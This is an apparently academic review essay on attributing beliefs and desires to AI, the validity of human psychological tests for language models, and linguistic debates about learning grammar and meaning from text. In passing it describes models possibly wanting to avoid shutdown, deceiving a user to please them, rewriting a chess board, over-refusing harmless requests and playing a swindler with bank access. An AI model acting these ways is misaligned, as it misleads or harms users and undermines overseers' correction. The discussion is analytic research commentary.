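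Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that understanding an AI system requires attributing something like beliefs and desires to it. If researchers find that the features for *kill* and *humans* are active in a model, they still don't know whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They need to identify the whole statement, or *proposition*, and not just the concepts in it. They also need to know what the model does with the proposition. A model that represents a war might be predicting it, trying to bring it about, or supposing it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call these relations *propositional attitudes*, and belief and desire are the standard examples.

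Chalmers expects critics to say that only minds have beliefs. He proposes broader categories, such as models of the world and goals, which don't presuppose a mind. We can say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70 without deciding whether it is conscious. He also distinguishes what a system stores from what it is using now. For example, a sleeping person still has the stored belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, the stored belief would be in the weights and the active judgement in the activations. This may help with the puzzle about Gemini, since a prompt can change the activations without changing any weights.

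*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) makes the strongest case for literal beliefs and desires, but in *language agents* rather than in language models alone. A language agent is a program that combines a language model with files where it records observations, goals and plans. The paper's main example is Smallville, a simulated town built in 2023 whose residents were language agents. One resident began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every other resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used the answers in its plans. It would be hard to say what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party.

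Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then go through the main philosophical theories of belief and desire.

| Theory | What it takes to have a belief or desire | Do language agents qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Tending to act and reason in the right ways | Yes |
| Interpretationism (Dennett's view) | Behaving in ways that make sense given the belief or desire | Yes |
| Representationalism | An internal representation that has the right content and effects | Yes |
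| Wide dispositionalism | The right tendencies, including tendencies to have conscious experiences | At most borderline, unless they are conscious |
| Hedonic theory of desire | Tending to feel pleasure when the desired thing seems to happen | No desires, unless they are conscious |
| Psychofunctionalism | A state with the role that the science of human thought gives it | Perhaps not |

Representationalism is usually the hardest of the popular theories to satisfy, because it sets conditions on what happens inside the system. A language agent satisfies it easily, because its memory contains English sentences about its observations and goals, and these sentences affect what it does.

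The argument is persuasive for such agents partly because their programmers built them to fit everyday psychology. The files preserve a goal from one day to the next, and ordinary software feeds it back to the model. A chatbot without such files may lack that stability. So someone can accept the whole argument for Smallville's residents and still doubt that a chatbot in a single conversation wants anything.

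### True beliefs and useful predictions

Whether a model has a belief and whether it is useful to say so are separate questions, except on theories such as Dennett's. Imagine a gigantic table that lists every possible input to a language model together with the answer the model would give. The table and the model behave identically, so attributing a belief to them predicts their answers equally well. An interpretationist who looks only at behaviour would have to say that both have the belief. A representationalist could say that the model has it but the table believes nothing, because looking up an answer involves none of the internal states that the theory requires. No observation of their answers could settle this disagreement. Although the table is too large to build, it shows that predicting a model's answers by attributing beliefs to it doesn't prove that it has them.

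An engineer can usually leave that question open and ask how far the prediction extends. "The assistant wants to avoid shutdown" may describe one experiment perfectly but fail when someone rewrites the prompt. To test it, the engineer can write down what the assistant should do in a new situation if it has this desire, and what it should do if it is only confused by conflicting instructions. The test can distinguish the two explanations only if they predict different behaviour. Even a successful description will have limits. Someone who left a keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is in a coat pocket or on the bed, and a model's beliefs may be vaguer still.

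### The mistake of dismissing every such description

Some people, having learned that a chatbot isn't a person, refuse to use any mental vocabulary for it. They may say that it only predicts the next word. That describes the pretraining task, but it doesn't help anyone work out which word comes next. Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that the belief detectors failed, also reject the usual arguments that language models can't have beliefs. Keeping track of what is true might help a model predict text, and experiments are needed to find out whether any model does so.

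Others say that a model is only playing a part. Shanahan and colleagues, who did most to popularise this description, warn against taking comfort in it. A model playing a character that wants to survive could do as much harm as a model that really wanted to. If a model with access to email and bank accounts plays a swindler, the victim loses money whether or not the model intended the fraud.

Summerfield and colleagues recommend a rule from animal psychology, which is to avoid explaining behaviour by complex thought when something simpler will do. But the simpler explanation still has to fit the facts. For example, bad play can explain why a model makes an odd chess move, but not why it repeatedly tries to rewrite the board.

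Some distinctions also disappear without mental vocabulary. Smith and colleagues point out that strategic deception means trying to give someone a false belief, so the concept makes no sense for a system without beliefs or aims. A model might say that France are the world champions because its information is out of date, or because it is trying to please a French user despite knowing better. The first problem calls for newer information and the second for different training, so an engineer has to ask what the model believes to tell which repair to make.

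## Psychological tests made for people

Psychologists can't observe a trait such as extraversion directly, so they infer it from test scores. Giving a language model the same test is the obvious way to find out whether it has the trait. A psychologist is likely to expect the score to mean what it would mean for a person.

### What a score depends on

A test has *construct validity* if its scores reflect the trait its designers meant it to measure. A test can be valid for one population and not for another. For example, an arithmetic test written in English may measure arithmetic skill in London, but in Lyon it may mostly measure how well students read English.

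Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) give a more extreme case in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. In the mirror test, researchers put a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and see whether it touches its forehead when it looks in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children.

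Psychological tests rely on facts about people that psychologists seldom need to check, any of which can be false of a language model. Someone who takes a reasoning test usually hasn't already read it many times along with the answers. Someone who understands a question gives much the same answer when it is reworded. People who agree that they are talkative mostly disagree that they are quiet, and their answers are somewhat related to how they behave.

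### The false-belief tests of 2023

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Psychologists often test it with stories about someone who has a false belief. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, reads the label. To pass, a child has to answer that Sam thinks the bag contains chocolate, even though the child knows it contains popcorn.

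Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave several models 40 tasks of this kind. A 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, about the level of a child of three and a half, and a January 2022 version solved 70%, about the level of a six-year-old. For GPT-3.5, *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports Kosinski's figure as 93%, about the level of a nine-year-old.

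Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then changed small details in the stories so that the right answer was reversed. When the bag was transparent, Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that she believed the bag held chocolate. The figure was 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, although he had moved it himself.

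When the story about the transparent bag continued with what Sam was delighted to have found, GPT-3.5 correctly favoured popcorn over chocolate, by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported that the model favoured chocolate here too, because his prompt contained an accidental double space. No psychologist would expect an extra space to change a person's answer about what Sam believes.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine solves a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but fails on 213 × 261, it probably memorised a table and never learned to multiply. He also rejected Kosinski's dilemma that either the models have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it in people. The tests can be valid for people but not for machines, because people and machines may reach the same answer by different processes.

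Kosinski's final version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), was much stricter. It matched each false-belief story with three in which the character's belief is true, then added reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. The same GPT-3.5 model solved only 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as six-year-olds. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because a model that is right 90% of the time on each story would pass all eight only 43% of the time if its errors were independent.

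Nobody had checked whether people would find Ullman's changes trivial. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave altered stories to 757 people, who also failed on half of the alterations. According to Hu and colleagues, the models still did significantly worse than people, so the criticism still holds, but a model doesn't have to pass every altered story to match people.

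### How newer models do

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, since newer models might have read his. They tested four *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out their reasoning before they answer. These were GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 3 mini. An answer earned full marks if both it and the reasoning were right, and half marks if it came close. In the table, a high number in the middle column is bad and a high number in the last column is good.

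| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's probability for the wrong belief | Average marks of the four newer models on new stories |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled container is transparent | 95% | 94% |
| Character can't read the label | 98% | 81% |
| Trusted friend said what was inside | 97% | 94% |
| Character wrote the label | 87% | 88% |
| Object moves between transparent containers | 94% | 13% |
| Object is *on* the containers, not *in* them | 97% | 0% |
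| Character was told of the move | 97% | 100% |

The failures with labels have largely disappeared. Two changes to the stories still caused nearly every model to fail, and de Haan and colleagues suggest that the models can't picture the room. The stories may partly explain the failures. In Ullman's story about a cat *on* a basket, John looks around the room when he returns, but in the new one Adu only enters the room, so a person might also expect him to go first to where he left his flower. De Haan and colleagues report no scores from people on these stories, so it is hard to judge how bad a score of zero is.

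There is better evidence that some reasoning models have overlearned the false-belief story. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a benchmark that scores false and true beliefs separately. OpenAI's o1-preview got 100% on false beliefs but only 36% on true ones, so a test with only false beliefs would have missed its errors. A model that always answered that the character will look where she left the object would get 100% and 0%. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, did worse on false beliefs (38.5%) than on true ones (80.5%).

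Other researchers have replaced stories with tasks in which the model has to act. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could bring about beliefs by planning and acting. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5's success rate was about 25 percentage points higher than people's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly worse.

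*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and people with games, in which a memorised story about a marble in a basket is little help. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 people who played. It did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication.

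Smaller models are less reliable. *CogBattery* (2026) compared people with 54 models, only nine of which had 27 billion weights or more. People answered 98.3% of false-belief questions correctly, while the models averaged 77.2%. The number of models that got all 14 main questions right varied from 16 to 34, depending on how the questions were presented.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The results show that the failures Ullman reported are no longer typical of the best models, but other altered stories may still be hard for them.

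### Personality questionnaires

A personality questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements such as "I am talkative". Some statements are reversed, such as "I am quiet", so that agreeing with them lowers the score for extraversion. People who agree more with the ordinary statements agree less with the reversed ones, with a correlation between −0.69 and −0.82. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Models that agreed more with the ordinary statements also agreed more with the reversed ones, with a correlation between +0.61 and +0.81. This kind of response bias explained 81 to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16% in people's.

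A model that answers 4 out of 5 to every statement can appear to have a personality. Each reversed statement is scored as 6 − 4 = 2, so the model averages 3.5 on a scale with six ordinary statements and two reversed ones, and 2.5 on a scale with two ordinary statements and six reversed ones. It seems to have more of the first trait than the second, but the difference comes entirely from how many statements on each scale are reversed.

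Even consistent answers may not predict what a model does. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' personality profiles were coherent but did not predict their choices in behavioural tasks. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) examines whether this failure comes from the questionnaires, since the broad traits they measure only weakly predict particular actions.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested a similar explanation by writing a questionnaire for language models. Its 300 statements covered habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. Contreras gave it to 25 models 30 times each and found that it measured five traits reliably. He then had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation between the models' self-reports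 and people's ratings was 0.09, which would explain less than 1% of the variation. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40.

With only 25 models, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but a strong one is unlikely. The result also limits what we can conclude from the fine-tuned models that correctly described themselves as risk-seeking. A model may correctly report a preference just trained into it and still describe its usual behavior poorly.

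Contreras also had language models rate the behaviour. On one trait, responsiveness, the models' descriptions of themselves agreed better with these ratings (0.53) than with people's ratings (0.18). Researchers often use a language model as a judge to save money, but doing so here would have made the questionnaire look more valid than it was.

### Errors in the other direction

Someone who has seen these results may start to dismiss every score. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two mistakes that come from treating people as the standard. *Auxiliary oversight* is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability, when something else could have caused the failure. *Mechanistic chauvinism* is denying that a model has an ability because it doesn't do the task the way people do.

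Psychologists already guard against auxiliary oversight in people by distinguishing *competence*, what someone is able to do, from *performance*, what they actually do. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves. Language models don't get nervous, but other factors can hide their competence.

A test can place an extra demand on a model that is unrelated to the ability being tested. Models matched average people on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without writing code. People must track positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet.

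Too little calculation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculation before answering. The model was given a situation in which someone trying to put glow sticks in jars had to buy larger jars, and it had to say what was too big. With few repetitions it favoured "jars", and with more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". In the game of employee and employer, GPT-4.1 earned far less than people when it simply chose a move, but it did about as well as people when the prompt asked it to predict the employer's choice first.

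Strachan and colleagues found a test whose scores misled in both directions. In one story, Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible without knowing that Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't give enough information to tell whether Lisa knew. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right, so its earlier answers had been too cautious. Llama 2, an older open model, had beaten people on the original question, where the right answer is always that the speaker didn't know. Further tests suggested that it tended to give that answer whatever the story.

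Blaming a failed test on something other than the ability it is meant to measure requires evidence, just as claiming success does. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) examined 40 errors by a system that first turns each story into an explicit record of events. In 13 of them the record was wrong, so those errors are weak evidence about theory of mind. In the other 27 the record was right, but the system reasoned badly about beliefs or about what would have happened otherwise.

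Millière and Rathkopf illustrate mechanistic chauvinism with addition. A model that looks up memorised sums can't add, because it fails on new ones, but a model with a general method can, even if no person would use that method. Researchers traced two parallel calculations that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add. On this view, the unusual method wouldn't count against the model's ability to add, which would depend on how many different sums the calculations can handle.

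Hu and colleagues put more weight on the method. They think much of the dispute over theory of mind arises because some researchers mean giving the same answers as people and others mean computing them in the same way. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how a model can answer well without computing its answers as people do. People who know where an object really is tend to overestimate the chance that a character who doesn't know will look there. GPT-5 showed no such bias and gave close to 100% to the place where the character believed the object to be. This answer is better than people's and suggests that GPT-5 reaches it differently. The difference can be useful to an engineer who wants a model to keep track of what users know, but it is a problem for a psychologist who wants to use the model in place of human participants.

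### Making a borrowed test usable

The questions have to be new, and some should look like the classic test but have the opposite answer. Publishing a failure can spoil the question for later tests, because a developer can train the model on it. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend testing open models, whose weights stay fixed.

Researchers should also reword the questions, change the order of the options and repeat the test. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends repeating these checks after a model is updated. Questionnaires must include reversed statements. If a model agrees with both a statement and its opposite, researchers shouldn't use its trait score.

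Researchers should test people and models under the same conditions. In one comparison, people handled grammar in deeply nested sentences better than models did, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better. Control questions also help identify the cause of a failure. Before asking what Sam believes about the transparent bag, a researcher can ask whether she can see the popcorn. A model that gets this wrong has trouble with transparency, regardless of how well it reasons about beliefs.

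Comparing a model's average with people's requires *measurement invariance*, which means that the same level of a trait leads to the same answers in both groups. A common way to describe the answer X to one statement is

X = τ + λξ + ε,

where ξ is the person's level of the trait, λ is how strongly the answer depends on it, τ is the answer at a trait level of zero, and ε is noise. Suppose λ is 1 for everyone, but τ is 2 for people and 3 for models, which agree more readily. Ignoring noise, a person with a trait level of 2 and a model with a level of 1 both answer 4. *Position* (2025) argues that without testing for invariance, nobody can interpret a model's score as they would a person's. *GYROval* notes that some questionnaires fail this test even between human cultures, and that researchers dispute how strict it should be.

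Finally, the score has to predict behaviour outside the test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) recommends comparing it with the model's behaviour in realistic tasks. The tasks should take place in a separate conversation, because a model that can still see its questionnaire answers may act in line with them. Sometimes the tasks make the questionnaire unnecessary. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a model refuses too many harmless requests can send it some and count the refusals.

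## Linguistics: whether grammar and meaning can be learned from text

Many linguists would not have expected a neural network to learn grammar from text alone, because they doubted that even children could learn it just from what they hear. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces this doubt to Noam Chomsky, who held that children have an innate "universal grammar" that limits which languages they consider.

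This view influenced many programmers in the 1960s and 1970s, who wrote grammar rules into their programs by hand. One such program, LUNAR, answered questions about Moon rocks for NASA. These programs took a lot of work to write and often failed when people phrased things unexpectedly.

### How a child learns to ask a question

English speakers turn "The boy is smiling" into a question by moving *is* to the front. A child who hears many such questions could infer that the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as *is* or *will*) or that it is to move the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules give "Is the boy smiling?", but they give different results for "The boy who is in the corner is smiling". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Is the boy who in the corner is smiling?", which no English speaker would say. Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Is the boy who is in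 the corner smiling?"

Only questions like this last one show directly which rule is right. Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimate that they make up less than 0.1% of the sentences spoken to children. Parents also don't explain which sentences are impossible. Yet most children follow the correct rule by about age five.

Linguists call this the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set it out in five steps:

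1. A learner has to find the correct rule among many possible ones.
2. What the learner hears is limited and noisy, and doesn't rule out most of the wrong rules.
3. Children reliably find the correct rule anyway.
4. It isn't obvious how a general-purpose learner could do this.
5. So children must have innate biases that are specific to language.

People draw two easily confused conclusions from this argument. The first is that a learner without innate grammar could never find the rule, however much language it heard. The second is that it couldn't find the rule from as little as a child hears. A network that learned English grammar from billions of words would refute the first conclusion but wouldn't test the second, because children hear far fewer words.

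Both conclusions used to be hard to test, because children were the only learners known to have mastered a human language, and researchers could not remove any innate grammar from a child to see what would happen. Neural networks have no built-in rules of grammar, so researchers can use them to test what a learner can do without such rules.

### Mixed results from earlier models

Yang and colleagues review the earlier attempts. Models that count short sequences of words seemed to learn question formation in 2005, but by 2008 other researchers had shown that this success didn't extend to other types of sentence. Neural networks trained to turn statements into questions mostly failed too, unless researchers built in some grammatical structure. Networks did better when they learned by predicting text or trained for much longer, but most of these results came from artificial sentences.

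Other experiments tested *islands*, parts of a sentence in which a question word can't fill a gap. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is acceptable, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not, because *who* is the object of *seeing*, inside the island. Large pretrained models handle many islands correctly, but Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir found in 2024 that the models missed some exceptions. For example, "Which letters did Ann file without reading?" is acceptable, although *which letters* is the object of *reading*, because it is also the object of *file*. In 2025 Chi-Yun Chang and colleagues used a stricter test and found that models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two kinds of island.

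These experiments used different tests and different amounts of text, so their results are hard to compare.

### Training on a child's amount of text

Yang and colleagues built one test for four phenomena that linguists often use in the argument:

- **Question formation**, as with the smiling boy.
- **Islands**, of three kinds.
- **Binding**, which determines whom a word like *herself* refers to. "The boy said the girl likes herself" is fine, but "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not.
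- ***Wanna***, which can replace *want to* in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The test has 4,500 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical one. A model gets a pair right if the grammatical sentence has the lower *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If a model gives every word in a text a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Guessing would score 50%.

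Estimates of how many words children have heard by age five range from 6 to 60 million. The researchers therefore trained models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller sets was transcribed speech, including speech to children and film subtitles, and the rest was simple writing. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes one word at a time and keeps a running memory, and with 5-gram models, which predict each word from only the previous four, using counts of short word sequences.

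For the three smaller sets, the researchers also removed the sentences that directly reveal the rules for question formation and binding. A model trained on the remaining text could learn those rules only from indirect evidence, such as simpler questions. In the table, the models trained on 100 million words had direct evidence, but those trained on 10 and 50 million did not. The children's scores come from older studies, with ages in brackets.

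| Phenomenon | Younger children | Older children | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million | Transformer, 100 million | 5-gram, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 38% (3–4½) | 80% (4½–6) | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Island: *after seeing* | 67% (3) | 78% (4) | 73.5% | 91.3% | 94.3% | 82.0% |
| Island: relative clause | 55.3% (3–4) | 92.5% (4–5) | 37.4% | 41.6% | 65.4% | 27.2% |
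| Binding | 57.5% (4–4½) | 89.4% (6–6½) | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 43.1% |
| *Wanna* | no score | no score | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% | 74.6% |

The children had to produce sentences or act them out, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the models'. Children who have to make up questions can't get half of them right by guessing. But the children improve quickly on all four phenomena with scores, while the transformers catch up only on the easier island.

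### How much the scores show

The transformers scored above chance overall on each of the four phenomena after training on only 10 million words, without direct evidence. Yang and colleagues treat this as evidence against the view that learners need innate syntax to arrive at the right rules.

For question formation, the best-known example, this is weak evidence. A model that always got 11% of the pairs right and chose at random on the rest would score 55.7%. More text didn't help, and with 100 million words the score was no longer distinguishable from chance. Without direct evidence, the 5-gram models also did better than the transformers at all three sizes. A 5-gram model never processes the opening auxiliary and the main verb together, so these models must have relied on short word patterns, and the transformers could have done the same.

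Binding is weaker evidence than it looks from the 5-gram models' scores, which were below 50%, because the average combines two sets of pairs. After 50 million words, the transformers scored 79.9% on the set that includes "The boy said the girl likes herself", where matching *herself* to the nearest noun gives the right answer. They scored only 50.3% on the set designed to test sentence structure. In half of that set's templates the nearest noun is wrong, as in "The girl said that the boy who saw the woman likes himself", so a model that always chose the nearest noun would score about 50%. The transformers may have learned a rule about distance instead of structure, which is the kind of mistake that, according to the argument, children avoid.

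After 50 million words, the LSTMs averaged 82.9% on islands, while the transformers averaged 72.2%. On question formation, however, the LSTMs scored 45.8%, which is below chance.

Restoring the direct evidence made no consistent difference. With 50 million words, the transformers' binding score was 65.1% without it and 62.1% with it. Sentences that provide direct evidence are rare. The filter for question formation, designed to err toward removing too many sentences, caught 0.22% of all sentences. At that rate, the set of 10 million words would contain about 3,000 such examples. The transformers made little use of them, so the shortage of direct evidence can't be the only thing limiting them.

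The type of text mattered more. Transformers trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia scored only 25.6% on *wanna*, which encyclopedias rarely use. They scored 61.0% on question formation, compared with 55.0% for transformers trained on the unfiltered child-sized set. Wikipedia's sentences are about three times as long, which may give a model more examples of clauses inside other clauses.

### Which claim survives

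Results from GPT-2 and GPT-5.4 are evidence against the claim that a learner without innate grammar can never find these rules. GPT-2, which has the same design as the larger transformers in the experiment but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7% on question formation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored over 96% on every kind of question when the researchers asked it which sentence was grammatical. GPT-5.4 was probably trained on linguistics textbooks that discuss such sentences, but textbooks are less likely to explain GPT-2's score, which came from comparing the probabilities it assigned to new sentences.

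The claim about how much input a child gets has held up much better. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. At six characters a word, that is nearly seven billion words, more than a hundred times the highest estimate of what a five-year-old has heard. It still did no better on question formation than the older children.

This doesn't prove that children have an innate grammar. Yang and colleagues suggest that speech may contain useful structure that current models can't exploit, or that children use something besides statistical learning. Seeing what people are talking about might help, but it can't be essential, since blind children also learn to speak.

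If children learn faster because they are born with knowledge of grammar, giving a network some structure should help it catch up. The researchers tried three additions on transformers trained on 10 million words:

- **Practice with brackets.** The model first learned to predict strings of nested brackets, which have a hierarchy but no words.
- **Sentence trees.** A separate program worked out the grammatical structure of each training sentence, and training pushed the model's attention to follow it.
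- **A short memory that grows.** Attention to a word *d* places back was reduced by a penalty of 0.6ᵗ × *d*, where *t* counts passes through the data. When *t* is 1, a word five places back gets a penalty of 3, which cuts its weight relative to the current word to 5% of what it would otherwise be. When *t* is 10, the penalty is 0.03 and the relative weight is 97%.

The sentence trees gave the best results on broader tests of grammar, followed by the growing memory. On the four phenomena in the argument, the gains were smaller and less consistent. Trees helped with binding and question formation, while brackets combined with the growing memory helped with islands. None of these additions closed the gap with children. Other ways of building in structure might work better, but a nativist can't assume that just any hierarchical bias will make a model learn as fast as a child.

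In *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, Chemla and Nefdt (2024) argue that even a model that learned as fast as a child couldn't refute nativism. Every learner needs biases, because without them it could only repeat its training data. Laboratories have also tested huge numbers of language models and kept the designs that did best on language, much as natural selection keeps successful animals. A fair test would choose learners at random from those with no bias towards language and train them on what children hear. Chemla and Nefdt know of no attempt to do this.

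Their objection refutes the idea that networks are blank slates. It gives weaker support to innate grammar, because transformers also work well on photographs, and a bias that helps with both text and images is unlikely to consist of rules about auxiliary verbs. Chomsky raises a separate objection, claiming that language models learn impossible languages just as easily as human ones.

### What words reveal about other words

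Although a network could learn perfect grammar without learning what any sentence means, text does contain information about meaning. In 1957 the linguist J. R. Firth wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". *Coffee* and *tea* both appear near *cup*, *hot* and *drink*, so even someone who knew neither word could guess that they have similar meanings.

Word2Vec, a small network published in 2013, turned this idea into arithmetic. It represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts the lists to predict which words occur together. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, with *man* at (1, 0), *woman* at (−1, 0), *king* at (1, 1) and *queen* at (−1, 1). Then

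king − man + woman = (1 − 1 − 1, 1 − 0 + 0) = (−1, 1) = queen.

In the real model, the lists are much longer and the result is only approximate, but Millière reports that *queen* is the nearest word. These lists relate words only to other words, so they don't connect *queen* to any woman.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text it gets. They use *form* for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and define meaning as a set of pairs,

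M ⊆ E × I,

where E contains expressions and I contains the things people intend to communicate with them. To understand an expression is to work out the intention behind it. Ordinary text contains the expressions but not the intentions, so it doesn't contain the pairs that the learner would need.

As in the argument about grammar, the data fit more than one answer. If everyone used *left* for right and *right* for left, people would write the same books, so a reader who had only the books couldn't tell which word names which side.

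Their main illustration is a thought experiment in which two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Small talk goes well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when an angry bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it has no useful advice.

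Bender and Koller also imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then asking it to run a program. Code alone doesn't show what a program does with its inputs. They admit the test is absurdly unfair, but say this is the point, because someone who knows what Java means can run Java.

In linguistics, the premise is that people learn language by interacting with others in a world they share. In one experiment, babies from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart from short sessions with a live speaker, but not from television. This is good evidence about how babies learn, but it doesn't establish that every learner needs a live speaker.

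### What GPT-2 said about the bear

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, framed as a story in which a survivalist gives advice. One answer was to punch the bear with a stick, run to the shop, wait until the bear had gone and then give her all the sticks. Another was to place the sticks over your head so that your heart would stop. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Four of its five answers gave a number (seven, six, ten and five), and one gave none. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and argued that it was also beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

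That prediction soon failed. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a blog post about the debate, reports that the writer Gwern Branwen gave several of the prompts to GPT-3, a larger model that was also trained only to predict text. GPT-3 got the sums right and, after Branwen worked on the prompt, gave reasonable advice about the bear.

The argument underestimated how much can be learned about the world from text alone. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies, because people always find new things to talk about. But, as with addition, a general method can cover cases the learner has never seen. Text about sticks, rope and bears contains a lot of information about how heavy, strong or dangerous they are. A model may be able to combine these facts into useful advice even if it could never recognise a bear.

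GPT-2's failures may also have been poor evidence. "To Dissect an Octopus" points out that GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, which include jokes, stories and mistakes, and that a strange story about a bear is a plausible web page. Treating its wrong continuations as proof that it lacked the information would be another case of auxiliary oversight.

### Does a good answer show understanding?

*To Dissect an Octopus* defends Bender and Koller by saying that they meant the bear example to illustrate their argument, not to test it. They claimed only that a system trained on text would fail some sufficiently sensitive test, and GPT-3 could pass many tests without disproving that. GPT-3's advice about the bear might also resemble park service leaflets in its training data, whereas the islander needed someone who could invent a solution. This defence works for the octopus story, but not for Bender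 and Koller's specific prediction about arithmetic.

Sceptics were right that sensible text is weak evidence of understanding, since people readily find meaning in the words of very simple programs. But a sceptic who dismisses every success can't learn anything from experiments. Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to design a test of common sense, said that if a statistical system passed, it would show that the test wasn't what its designers had thought. Systems later scored over 90%. She had some reason to say this, because other researchers found patterns in the questions that made them easier than intended. A sceptic can still learn from experiments by saying in advance which result would count as evidence of understanding.

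Bender and Koller came close to doing this with translation. They wrote that if models trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as models trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that one could keep the conclusion by deciding that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. In later slides on generative AI, Bender still teaches that language models don't "understand".

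Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If understanding means connecting words to the things they stand for, a text-only model lacks something, however good its answers are. If it means using information correctly, each ability has to be tested separately. A model needs the second kind of understanding to give an engineer advice about bears, while a robot also needs the first kind to pick up the right stick.

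The argument also covers fewer systems than people often assume. Bender and Koller say a model might learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from code that includes tests with inputs and expected outputs. Modern chatbots also learn from people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings carry some information about what the users wanted. The argument as stated doesn't apply to models trained in these ways.

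The gap between text and the world still helps predict the errors of a model trained only on text. People mention what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows, so they write about black sheep more often than their numbers would suggest. A model that estimated the colour of sheep from how often each phrase appears would overestimate how many sheep are black.

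## Linguistics: languages no human could learn

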